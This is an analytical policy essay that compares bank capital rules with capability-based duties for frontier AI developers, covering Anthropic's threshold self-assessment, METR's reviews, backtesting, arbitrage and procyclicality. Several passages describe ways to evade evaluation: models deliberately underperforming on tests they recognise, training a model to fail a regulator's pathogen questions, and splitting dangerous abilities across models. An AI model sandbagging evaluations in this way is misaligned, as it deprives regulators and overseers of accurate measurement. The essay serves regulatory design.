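California's SB 53 lets a developer write its own capability thresholds, and most companies' frameworks also let the developer decide when an AI model has crossed one. A bank that uses an internal risk model has less freedom, because the regulator writes the capital formula and approves the model.

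The best-documented case of such self-measurement is Anthropic's 2026 assessments against its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions for meeting the threshold. Progress in capabilities must reach, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic revised the threshold shortly before using it and describes the change in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

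In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

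METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

METR also made its own estimate after spending 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.

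With a range that wide, nobody can say whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Under a graded rule, the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would hardly affect the company's duties, so the company would have less reason to argue about which side of two it was on. The difference between 1.1 and 2.9 would still matter a great deal. One answer is to base duties on the upper end of the range, as Mehta does.

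Anthropic's February report argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey was too small and poorly framed to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and other later evidence supported it, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

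One miscounted answer and one generous rounding are much weaker evidence of bias than 238,000 German loan records. No one has compared what AI developers report when a rating affects their duties with what they report when it doesn't. But AI developers have a similar incentive and more discretion than the banks did. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limit of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

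### What an outside reviewer can see and publish

The public learned about the gap between Anthropic's two versions because the company had shown METR the private one. But the terms of such reviews depend on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic did neither, and METR expected different terms in future.

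For the larger November assessment, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for both safety and business reasons, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

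Bank supervision deals with this problem by giving officials a legal right to see confidential records. An AI regulator would need the same right. A private reviewer who depends on a company's invitation may hesitate to be harsh, and a company that dislikes the first review doesn't have to ask for another.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law with such a duty. If the auditors only check that a developer has followed its own framework, a company with lax thresholds could pass every year.

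The bank evidence suggests that audits are also more useful when auditors are answerable for careless work and the regulator has enough staff to study each developer closely. In Mariathasan and Merrouche's sample, approval lowered reported risk by less in countries where outside auditors faced greater legal liability, and in countries where each supervisor was responsible for fewer banks. This is only a correlation across countries.

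### A backtest for AI

Auditors could also check a developer's past forecasts, as bank supervisors do with trading models. Before releasing a model, the developer would forecast an upper limit for each dangerous ability, meaning the highest rating anyone will get from the model within a year. It would set these limits so that 19 out of 20 should hold. Testers would keep working on the model after release, and any rating above its limit would count as an exception.

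Suppose a developer measures a model's hacking ability at 55 out of 100 and sets the limit at 62. Eight months later, outside testers connect the model to better tools and measure 70. In the earlier example of a graded duty, the required testing hours double with every ten points. A rating of 62 therefore requires about 460 hours of outside testing and a rating of 70 requires 800, so the developer has done little more than half the testing the model needed.

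The developer's duties should depend on the limit of 62 rather than the measurement of 55. Otherwise the developer could avoid exceptions by forecasting 100 every time, without taking on more duties. Value-at-risk discourages inflated forecasts in the same way, because a bank that makes them has to hold more capital.

A developer that releases four models a year and forecasts ten abilities for each makes 40 forecasts. If its limits are as reliable as it says, about two will fail. The regulator could respond to a larger number by adding points to the developer's limits in the following year:

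| Exceptions out of 40 | Consequence in the following year |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | None |
| 5–6 | Add 5 points to every limit |
| 7–8 | Add 10 points to every limit |
| 9 or more | Outside testers set the limits |

If the exceptions are independent, an accurate developer has a 5% chance of a penalty, while one whose limits fail 15% of the time has a 74% chance. Ten extra points would not deter a developer that understates its ratings by thirty, so the last row matters for the same reason as the supervisor's power to reject a bank's model.

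In practice the exceptions would not be independent, because one new way of connecting models to tools could raise dozens of ratings in the same month. A regulator could check whether other developers had missed the same improvement and, if they had, treat the exceptions as poor foresight rather than concealment. The regulator should still add the points, because the models would be more capable than the developers had forecast.

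The regulator would also have to decide what counts as the same model. Bank regulators had a similar problem, because a day's trading result includes deals made after the forecast. The Basel Committee encouraged banks to also run the test on the portfolio as it stood at the time of the forecast. For AI, testers could keep one count for the unchanged model, whatever tools it is given, and another for versions that users have trained further. The second count matters most for models that anyone can download.

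An AI model's ability may stay hidden until someone tests for it, unlike a trading loss, which appears in a bank's accounts regardless. A developer could therefore avoid exceptions by limiting outsiders' access. To prevent this, the regulator could require a fixed amount of testing after release, perhaps 500 hours per model, by testers the developer does not choose. Models that a company uses only internally would need the same testing under confidentiality rules.

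Even a well-run backtest reveals an underestimated ability only after people have been using the model. That delay may be tolerable for ordinary hacking, where early misses can improve later forecasts, but finding out after release is too late for an ability that could help someone cause a pandemic. For abilities with a separate trigger, outside testers should measure the model before release, and the developer's own estimate should be able to raise the resulting rating but never lower it.

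## Weight arbitrage: changing the activity so that the rule sees less risk

A backtest can expose a bank whose risk estimates are too low, but it does nothing about a bank that estimates honestly and rearranges its business to attract lower weights. Both practices are weight arbitrage, which means lowering the measured risk, and so the requirement, without lowering the real risk to match. Rearranging a business takes lawyers, investors and time, so it pays only if

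$$(K_0 - K_1)\times c > F$$

where $K_0$ is the capital requirement before the change, $K_1$ is the requirement after it, $c$ is the extra yearly cost of using capital instead of debt, and $F$ is the yearly cost of the new arrangement.

If a change frees $10 million of capital, and capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, the bank saves $500,000 a year. It will make the change if arranging it costs less than that.

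Some of these changes correct a regulator's mistake. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), by a Basel Committee working party of Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, noted that the 1988 weights left a gap between the capital banks had to hold and the capital they thought they needed, especially for their best loans. In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), the Federal Reserve economist David Jones described arbitrage as a safety valve when requirements are far too high. But a bank that gets rid of the loans with excessive weights still keeps those whose weights are too low for their risk.

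### The riskiest assets in each class

Any weight that covers a range of assets favours the riskiest of them, as the flat 6% rule of the 1980s did. Basel II's standardised approach gave asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid from a pool of loans, a weight of 20% whether they were rated AAA or AA−. A bank therefore needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of either. If the AAA security earned 0.2% a year more than the bank's borrowing cost and the AA− security earned 0.8% more, the yearly return on required capital would be 12.5% for the first and 50% for the second.

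Jackson and colleagues found the early research on this behaviour inconclusive, because outsiders could hardly measure how much risk a bank was taking. Efing (2016), in *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework*, had better data, covering every asset-backed security that German banks held between 2007 and 2012. Among securities with the same risk weight, banks near the 8% minimum were almost twice as likely to buy one that yielded a percentage point more. Banks with capital ratios above 17% showed no such preference.

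The banks near the minimum capital requirement bought securities that yielded 0.25 percentage points more than the ones other banks bought, but required 4.8 cents less capital per euro. Efing estimates that this quadrupled the return on the required capital. Nine months after purchase, borrowers had fallen behind on a larger share of the loans behind these securities. The published version, *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (Efing, 2020), adds that the investments tended to lose value.

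Efing concedes that this doesn't prove the weights caused the behaviour. Owners of a thinly capitalised bank have little to lose, so they might gamble under any rules. He tested this by replacing the risk-weighted ratio with the leverage ratio, which ignores weights. If thin capital alone explained the gambling, the leverage ratio should have predicted it at least as well, but it didn't. Only banks short of capital by the weighted measure chose the riskier securities.

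### A securitisation worked through

In a securitisation, a bank moves loans into a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. If the investors bear the losses, the bank should need less capital. Before 2007, many banks got the lower capital requirement even though they would still bear the losses.

They did this through conduits, entities that bought assets lasting three to five years and paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of company loans and the $80 million of capital they require:

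1. The bank sells the loans to a conduit, which raises the $1 billion by selling commercial paper to money market funds.
2. The bank promises to repay the funds if the conduit can't sell new paper when the old paper falls due.
3. Regulators treat the promise as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers. US rules from 2004 count only 10% of it, so the capital requirement falls to $8 million.
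4. The bank uses the other $72 million of capital to support $900 million of new company loans.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loans whose losses fall on the bank | $1,000 million | $1,900 million |
| Required capital | $80 million | $80 million |
| Capital left if 5% of the loans' value is lost | $30 million | −$15 million |

The bank still reports a capital ratio of 8%, but a loss it could once have survived would now bankrupt it. At a cost of capital of five percentage points, the conduit saves the bank $3.6 million a year, more than enough to pay the lawyers and rating agencies.

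Formally, the bank's promise did not cover loans that had already defaulted. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that this exception hardly mattered because contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Investors could therefore collect their money before the loans officially counted as defaulted.

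This commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and by December the total had dropped to $833 billion. Yet only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with this type of guarantee lost nothing. If the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, as Acharya and colleagues assume, the banks and other sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and investors lost at most about $5 billion.

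There is good evidence that capital rules were an important motive for sponsoring conduits. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the lower capital requirement, sponsored none. Elsewhere, banks with less equity for their size made more use of the guarantees that saved capital, but not of other guarantees. Conduits earned only about 0.1% of their assets a year, while the normal amount of capital would have cost 0.4%. Most would have lost money under the ordinary rules, so the exemption probably encouraged banks to make new investments as well as to move existing ones into conduits.

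US regulators had a chance to stop this after the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in similar entities, collapsed in 2001. In 2003, accounting rules made banks put conduits back on their balance sheets, but in July 2004 bank regulators permanently let banks leave these assets out of their risk-weighted assets. The stalled market then started to grow again. The capital that the 30 largest sponsors avoided holding averaged only 6% of the capital they had, but for the German bank Sachsen Landesbank it was 80%. Sachsen needed a rescue eight days after BNP Paribas's announcement.

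Banks now use a different method, in which investors do take on some of the risk. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans and pays investors a fee to cover the first losses on them. Such deals covered about €300 billion of euro-area banks' company loans at the end of 2024, five times as much as in 2018, according to Osberghaus and Schepens (2026), in *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?*

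They give an example of a bank with €10 of capital and two equally risky loans of €100, one weighted at 40% and the other at 60%. If the bank transfers all the risk of the 60% loan, it can make a new €150 loan at a 40% weight and report the same capital ratio. But its €10 of capital now supports €250 of loans instead of €200, and each euro lent is as risky as before.

Osberghaus and Schepens tested whether banks choose loans this way by studying a European rule that lowers the risk weight on loans to small firms. The reduction ends at €50 million of revenue, so the risk weight jumps there even though firms just below and just above the threshold are nearly alike. A jump of 15 percentage points made banks up to 70% more likely to transfer a loan. After a transfer, the bank updated its estimate of the borrower's default risk 12% to 25% less often than other banks lending to the same company,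 which suggests that it was monitoring the borrower less closely.

### AAA mortgage securities

A securitisation usually divides its securities into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and the highest, often rated AAA, takes the last. In November 2001, the US Recourse Rule cut the capital requirement for privately issued AAA and AA tranches from at least 4% to 1.6% (Miller, 2017, *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis*). A bank with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it sold them and bought AAA securities backed by similar mortgages, it needed only $1.6 million.

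The AAA securities were safer in an ordinary year, because other investors took the first losses. But a nationwide slump could make so many borrowers default at once that losses reached the top tranche. A bank that held many different AAA securities was therefore much less diversified than it looked.

Miller found that large banks which created securitisations bought more of these tranches after the rule changed. Before the crisis, their holdings were approaching the size of their capital buffers. According to the Mercatus Center, which published his paper, bank groups that had sent regulators comments on the proposed rule raised these holdings from about 1% to 7% of their portfolios by early 2007, while groups that had not commented stayed at about 1%.

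Miller doesn't claim to have shown that the rule caused the purchases, and there is evidence that the rule alone doesn't explain them. Every US bank faced the same low weight, but *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) estimates that the median bank had less than 0.2% of its assets in highly rated tranches, while Citigroup had 10.7%, or about $201 billion, including holdings off its balance sheet. Banks that created more securitisations held more of the tranches, perhaps because they wanted to reassure other buyers or could not sell them all.

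Erel and colleagues accept that arbitrage may still have mattered if it was most valuable to the banks that created securitisations. The cost of the arrangement, $F$, may also explain part of the difference. A bank that already employed specialists in these securities could buy more at little extra cost, while a small lender would have had to hire a team. A loophole can therefore do serious damage even if most firms never use it. Citigroup's bank wrote off $18 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and all but $1 billion of that came directly or indirectly from such tranches.

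### Lending that leaves the banks

A capital rule can also drive lending to firms it doesn't cover. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) argued that excessive requirements had this effect and said that mortgage business had been moving to nonbanks for 15 years. She was arguing for lower requirements, and she didn't estimate how much of the shift capital rules had caused. Jackson and colleagues had earlier been unable to tell whether the 1988 accord made banks less competitive, because so many other things affect competition.

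Banks can remain exposed to risk they have transferred to investors. Osberghaus and Schepens found that banks were 57% to 66% more likely to sell synthetic risk transfers to investors who also borrowed from them. They estimate that bank loans financed about a quarter of these investments, although bank debt averaged only 4% of the investors' assets. If a deep recession ruined such an investor, the bank could lose both its protection and its loan.

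### Fitting an AI model to the test

AI developers already shape their models to do well on tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems, was no longer a useful measure. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct answers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Developers may not have intended to train on the problems, since they came from public code.

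Choosing which version to submit is more deliberate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied a ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many results makes a model look better than it is. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

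The version of a model that scores best may not be the one people can use. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry on a popular chat benchmark was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The ordinary version ranked below several older competitors, as TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

These developers wanted high scores. If high scores brought legal duties, they would want low ones, and the same methods would work in reverse. A developer could test 27 versions of a model and submit the weakest result. It could also train the model to fail the regulator's questions about pathogens while it could still answer slightly different ones. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised. So the technique is possible, and developers do select results when it benefits them.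 There is no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of a developer lowering a dangerous-capability score to avoid a legal duty, but few duties yet depend on such scores.

A developer could also behave like Efing's German banks and look for the most valuable abilities among those that add least to the score, though this is only a possibility for now. It would be harmless if the score left out only translation and poetry, but dangerous if it left out, for example, sabotage of industrial equipment.

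### Splitting a model, or changing it after the test

A developer could deliberately create the kind of pair that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe by dividing dangerous abilities between two models so that neither scores high. The table reuses the earlier example, in which four abilities have equal weight and the testing duty begins at a score of 40.

| | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Autonomy | Weighted sum | Hours of outside testing |
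|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 35 | 0 |
| A and B together | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 200 |

A customer could have Model B plan an attack and call on Model A for each technical step. A separate trigger for cyber would apply to Model A if regulators set it at 80 or below, but no trigger for a single ability would measure what the two models can do together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the hard but innocent parts of a task to a strong model with safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without them. The combination produced hacking scripts and other harmful material far more often than either model alone. Their experiment tested misuse by attackers, however, and no developer is known to have split a model to escape a rule.

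Adding something after the test is much easier. If better software and more running time raise a model's score from 60 to 75 a month later, the developer has done 400 hours of testing instead of 1,131. Extra running time alone can raise a score substantially. ARC Prize, which tests models on visual puzzles, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of them in one configuration and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

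Developers regularly add tools to existing models, and they would do so even if there were no capital-style rule to avoid. There is no evidence that they time these changes to escape duties.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems after learning from a model about twenty times its size. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Distillation can therefore give considerable ability to a model whose own training falls below a compute threshold.

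A capability score handles distillation better than a compute threshold does, because testers measure the finished model however it acquired its abilities. Distillation would defeat the score only if the regulator tested the small, distilled model on release and ignored the large one still inside the company. Small models are also cheaper to run, so developers have a commercial reason to distil, and the practice is not in itself evidence of avoidance.

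### Staying inside the company or moving abroad

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and the internal version may be the most capable one they have. Mehta points out that the EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but that tools a company never intends to put on the market remain largely outside formal rules. California's law partly covers such tools, because it requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

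In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The reported motive was safety, not avoiding a rule, but the effect could resemble that of a conduit, with the risk staying in the company while the regulator stops counting it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

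A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules. Mehta lists such havens among the ways his proposal might fail, and thinks common minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to deter them. No leading developer is known to have moved its training abroad to avoid safety duties, but some have taken the milder step of withholding products. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 barred people and companies based in the EU from directly using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

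### Cheaper and dearer than for banks

Setting up a conduit required investors, a credit rating and a bank's guarantee, but submitting the weakest of 27 versions requires almost nothing extra, because developers already save many versions during training. Adding tools after a test improves the model and earns the developer money, so $F$ in the formula at the start is negative and the change is profitable even if it avoids no obligation.

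Splitting a model in two would usually cost more than splitting a pool of loans. Investors with different appetites for risk will buy different tranches, but most customers want one model that can do everything. The cost would fall if the developer sold both models through a single product that passed work between them. A regulator should therefore test the product as well as the individual models.

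Developers can avoid rules that apply only on release by keeping a model internal, but this can cost far more than it saves. If the model would earn $1 billion a year, no developer would give that up to avoid 1,600 hours of testing, which would cost $800,000 at $500 an hour. Obligations that delayed release by six months would cost $500 million in revenue, which could change the decision. Internal use also has value, especially if the model speeds up the company's research, and the greater that value, the less the company loses by withholding the model.

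Moving abroad costs more for a developer that trains large models than for a bank. A bank can book a loan through a foreign subsidiary, but a developer needs data centres, electricity and specialist staff, and it still has to obey local law wherever it sells. A finished model is much easier to move, because a company can copy it to servers in another country in hours. Rules based on where a model runs would therefore be easier to escape than rules based on where its customers are.

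The cheap methods weaken one of the main arguments for graded duties, which is that a small cut in the score saves too little to be worth cheating for. If a developer can avoid fifteen points by adding its tools a month late, it saves 731 hours of testing, or about $365,000, at no cost.

Regulators may also find it harder to see what developers have done than what banks have done. Osberghaus and Schepens could study synthetic risk transfers because euro-area banks must flag every transferred loan in a central register. A developer can give a model new tools without involving an outside investor or lender, so a regulator would need a similar rule requiring developers to report each major change.

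## Procyclicality: requirements that loosen while danger is growing

A requirement can also loosen without anyone gaming it. If required capital follows measured risk, it is lowest at the height of a boom, when borrowers look safest and banks are making many of the loans that will later fail. It is highest in a recession, when new capital is hardest to find. This procyclicality amplifies the economic cycle, and requirements based on a capability score could similarly loosen while danger is growing.

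### How required capital swings with the economy

Suppose a bank has $80 million of capital and has lent $1 billion to companies, and it expects 1% of them to default within a year. In a recession it doubles that estimate, and loan losses use up $5 million of its capital. The table applies Basel II's formula for company loans, with the same recovery rate and loan length as before.

| Economy | Expected default rate | Risk weight | Capital required for $1 billion of loans | The bank's capital | Loans that capital can support |
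|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.5% | 69.6% | $55.7 million | $80 million | $1,437 million |
| Normal | 1% | 92.3% | $73.9 million | $80 million | $1,083 million |
| Recession | 2% | 114.9% | $91.9 million | $75 million | $816 million |

The recession leaves the bank $16.9 million short of its required capital. It can sell new shares when investors least want them, or it can cut its lending by $184 million. Under Basel I's flat 100% weight, the same bank would have been $5 million short and could have closed the gap by cutting lending by $62.5 million. If many banks cut lending at once, more companies run out of cash and default, and the estimates rise again.

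In a boom, the bank can lend 44% more than it does now without raising any capital. Its estimates of default risk are low because few companies have failed recently, but that is weak evidence of how the new loans will do in the next recession.

### German lending after Lehman

It is hard to prove that capital rules cause banks to cut lending in a recession, because companies also want to borrow less and weak banks would cut back anyway. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2013), in *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, separated these causes using Germany's gradual switch to internal models. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the 41 banks in their sample that were adopting internal models had moved only some of their loans. A rise in expected defaults increased the capital requirement for the loans they had moved, while the rest kept a fixed risk weight of 100%.

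The average estimated probability of default rose from 4.1% before the crisis to 7.8% afterwards. For loans under internal models, this added about €0.54 to the capital required per €100 lent. Banks cut these loans by 3.7% more than loans with fixed weights. The main test compared loans to the same company from different banks, so a fall in that company's demand for credit could not explain the difference. The 2016 journal version of *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* reports a difference of 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

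Companies could not easily replace the lost credit. Total borrowing fell by 5% to 10% more for a company whose loans were all under internal models than for one whose loans all had fixed weights. Among the banks using internal models, those that entered the crisis with less capital cut lending more, as we would expect if the capital requirement caused the cuts. Banks also cut most where doing so freed the most capital, on large loans and on companies whose risk estimates had worsened most.

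The smaller loan book may have made each bank safer. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel do not say whether this benefit outweighed the harm to borrowers, but they cite a theoretical model by the economists Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez that contains the same trade-off. In that model, banks cannot issue new shares whenever they like, so they keep spare capital in good times. It is not enough to prevent a sharp fall in lending in a recession, but risk-sensitive requirements still make banks less likely to fail than flat ones do.

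### Smoothing the requirement

One remedy is to estimate default rates over a whole economic cycle instead of for the coming year. A company's risk weight then changes little when a recession starts. But a supervisor can no longer check the estimate against a single year's defaults, and a bank can dismiss several bad years as part of the cycle. German banks' models estimated current risk, which is partly why their requirements moved so much.

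Basel III added two buffers on top of the minimum requirement. One of them, the conservation buffer, is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank may let its capital fall into this buffer, but it must then keep a growing share of its profits instead of paying them to shareholders and staff. The buffer is meant to give banks capital they can use up in a recession without falling below the minimum.

The countercyclical buffer can add up to another 2.5% in a boom, and national authorities can release it when trouble comes. The Basel Committee's guide for setting it is the gap $g$ between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio, in percentage points:

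$$\text{buffer} = \begin{cases} 0 & g \le 2 \\ 2.5\% \times \dfrac{g-2}{8} & 2 < g < 10 \\ 2.5\% & g \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

If credit is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide suggests a buffer of 1.25%. Authorities may depart from the guide, which matters because GDP often falls faster than credit at the start of a recession. This pushes the ratio up and can raise the suggested buffer during a downturn. *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, a critique by Repullo and Jesús Saurina, warns that using the gap mechanically would tend to lower requirements when growth is high and raise them when it is low.

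The countercyclical buffer's record is mixed. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, the Bank of England immediately cut its buffer from 1% to zero. The United States had nothing to release because it had never raised its own buffer above zero. A buffer is useful only if regulators raise it before a crisis, when the case for it looks weakest. Supervisors in many countries also urged banks to draw on their other buffers, but most banks were reluctant. Investors expect a bank to rebuild whatever it uses, so drawing on a buffer can depress the bank's share price. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel doubt that a countercyclical buffer would have helped much against a shock as sudden as Lehman's collapse.

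### Competition as the AI cycle

A recession doesn't change how capable an AI model is. The pressure on AI developers comes from competition and is strongest when progress is fastest. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that spends three extra months on testing could therefore lose its lead. When a rival releases a stronger model, the danger rises, and companies also stand to lose more by being cautious.

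Banks face tighter requirements in a downturn, but AI has no equivalent downturn because capabilities don't decline. So requirements could loosen during a race and never tighten again, either through the risk weights or through the companies' own safety frameworks.

### Weights that follow the frontier

Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and reach, each measured relative to the industry's leaders, so an unchanged model's score falls when a rival advances. A research agent with the industry's longest time horizon would have an autonomy of 1 if a regulator measured autonomy that way. If the agent was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and had a reach of 0.2, its ECAR would be 6 × 10²⁵, enough for Mehta's illustrative top tier.

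If the leading horizon rises tenfold in the following year, the agent's ECAR drops to 6 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of what that tier requires, even though the agent can still do everything it could do before. Its requirement loosens more when the leading horizon rises faster.

A reasonable argument for some adjustment is that a model that could break into most company networks in 2025 may be less dangerous once defenders have used stronger models to find and fix the same flaws. But this depends on what defenders have done, and a competitor's launch is poor evidence of that. The argument also applies much less to pathogens, since a better AI model elsewhere doesn't make anyone immune. A regulator should lower a weight only with evidence that society has become better protected against that kind of harm.

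Compute thresholds can loosen in the same way. If the European Union raised its 10²⁵ threshold each year to keep covering only a handful of the most advanced models, the extra duties would stop applying to a model just above today's threshold, even though the model had become no safer.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

Several companies have said in their safety frameworks that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the reduction, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described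 there might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a clause much like OpenAI's, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause.

These clauses rest on marginal risk, the harm one more model adds beyond what attackers can already do. Suppose one developer releases a model without safeguards and attackers use it to cause $1 billion of damage a year. A second, equally capable model without safeguards might raise the damage only to $1.1 billion, because attackers already have most of what they need. The second developer can truthfully call its contribution small, and so can a third and a fourth.

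If the first developer restores its safeguards or a court makes it withdraw the model, the damage barely falls, because attackers can switch to any of the remaining models. It would have fallen close to zero if the other developers had kept their protections. Each company's decision to weaken them looked harmless at the time, but together the decisions removed the chance to recover.

OpenAI's conditions limit this, especially the requirement to stay safer than the rival. But being safer than a rival with almost no safeguards means little, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions hold. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to justify any material change to its framework, but it isn't clear that using a clause already in the framework would count as one.

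The best argument for the clauses is that a cautious company could lose customers to a reckless one, leaving more people using the less safe product. A regulator can address this problem better than a company can. It could require any developer that wants to relax its safeguards to report the rival's release first, and the regulator could then act against the rival.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included commitments to pause. Mehta points out that version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced them with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The public can learn more about the company's current models from a risk report than from a promise, but the report doesn't commit the company to stop. Mehta sees the change as another reason for AI developers to have an equivalent of "living wills", the plans that large banks prepare for their own failure. An AI developer's plan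 would describe how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model.

### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta would counter racing with an AI version of the countercyclical buffer. His Capability Surge Index measures how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories has been growing. He supplements it with two faster signals, which are models crossing preset danger thresholds and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Duties would tighten during a surge and relax in calmer periods.

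Officials would have to respond publicly to the index when setting duties but could depart from it, as with the credit gap. Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish a real acceleration in the technology from competitive racing or the spread of ideas, but says the credit gap has a similar weakness. He also argues that a system that relaxes during plateaus is more likely to survive changes of government than one that only tightens.

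The main input is flawed because ECAR uses a relative scale. If every leading laboratory doubled the autonomy of its models in a year, while effective compute and reach stayed the same, the most autonomous system would still be rated 1. The other systems' autonomy ratings would not change either, so combined ECAR would stay the same. The index would not reflect the surge unless one of the supplementary signals picked it up. An index based on fixed scales would avoid this problem.

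Those signals depend on the choice of tests, so a regulator could report acceleration or none from the same models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but there was only about a year of earlier data, which made a change hard to detect.

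An index of growth also wouldn't tighten requirements during steady growth. If abilities rose tenfold every year, the proportional growth rate would be constant, so the index and the extra duties tied to it would stay the same while models became a hundred times as capable in two years. If progress then stopped, the index would fall to zero and the extra duties would lapse just when models were at their most capable.

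Releasing a bank's buffer in a recession makes sense because capital exists to absorb losses, and a recession brings them. That reasoning doesn't carry over to safeguards on a dangerous model, which hold no reserve for a regulator to release. A plateau in capabilities may make an existing model more dangerous for a while, as more people get access to it and find better ways to use it. Mehta's base requirement would remain when the surge duties relaxed, which helps, but the base can also shrink on his relative scale.

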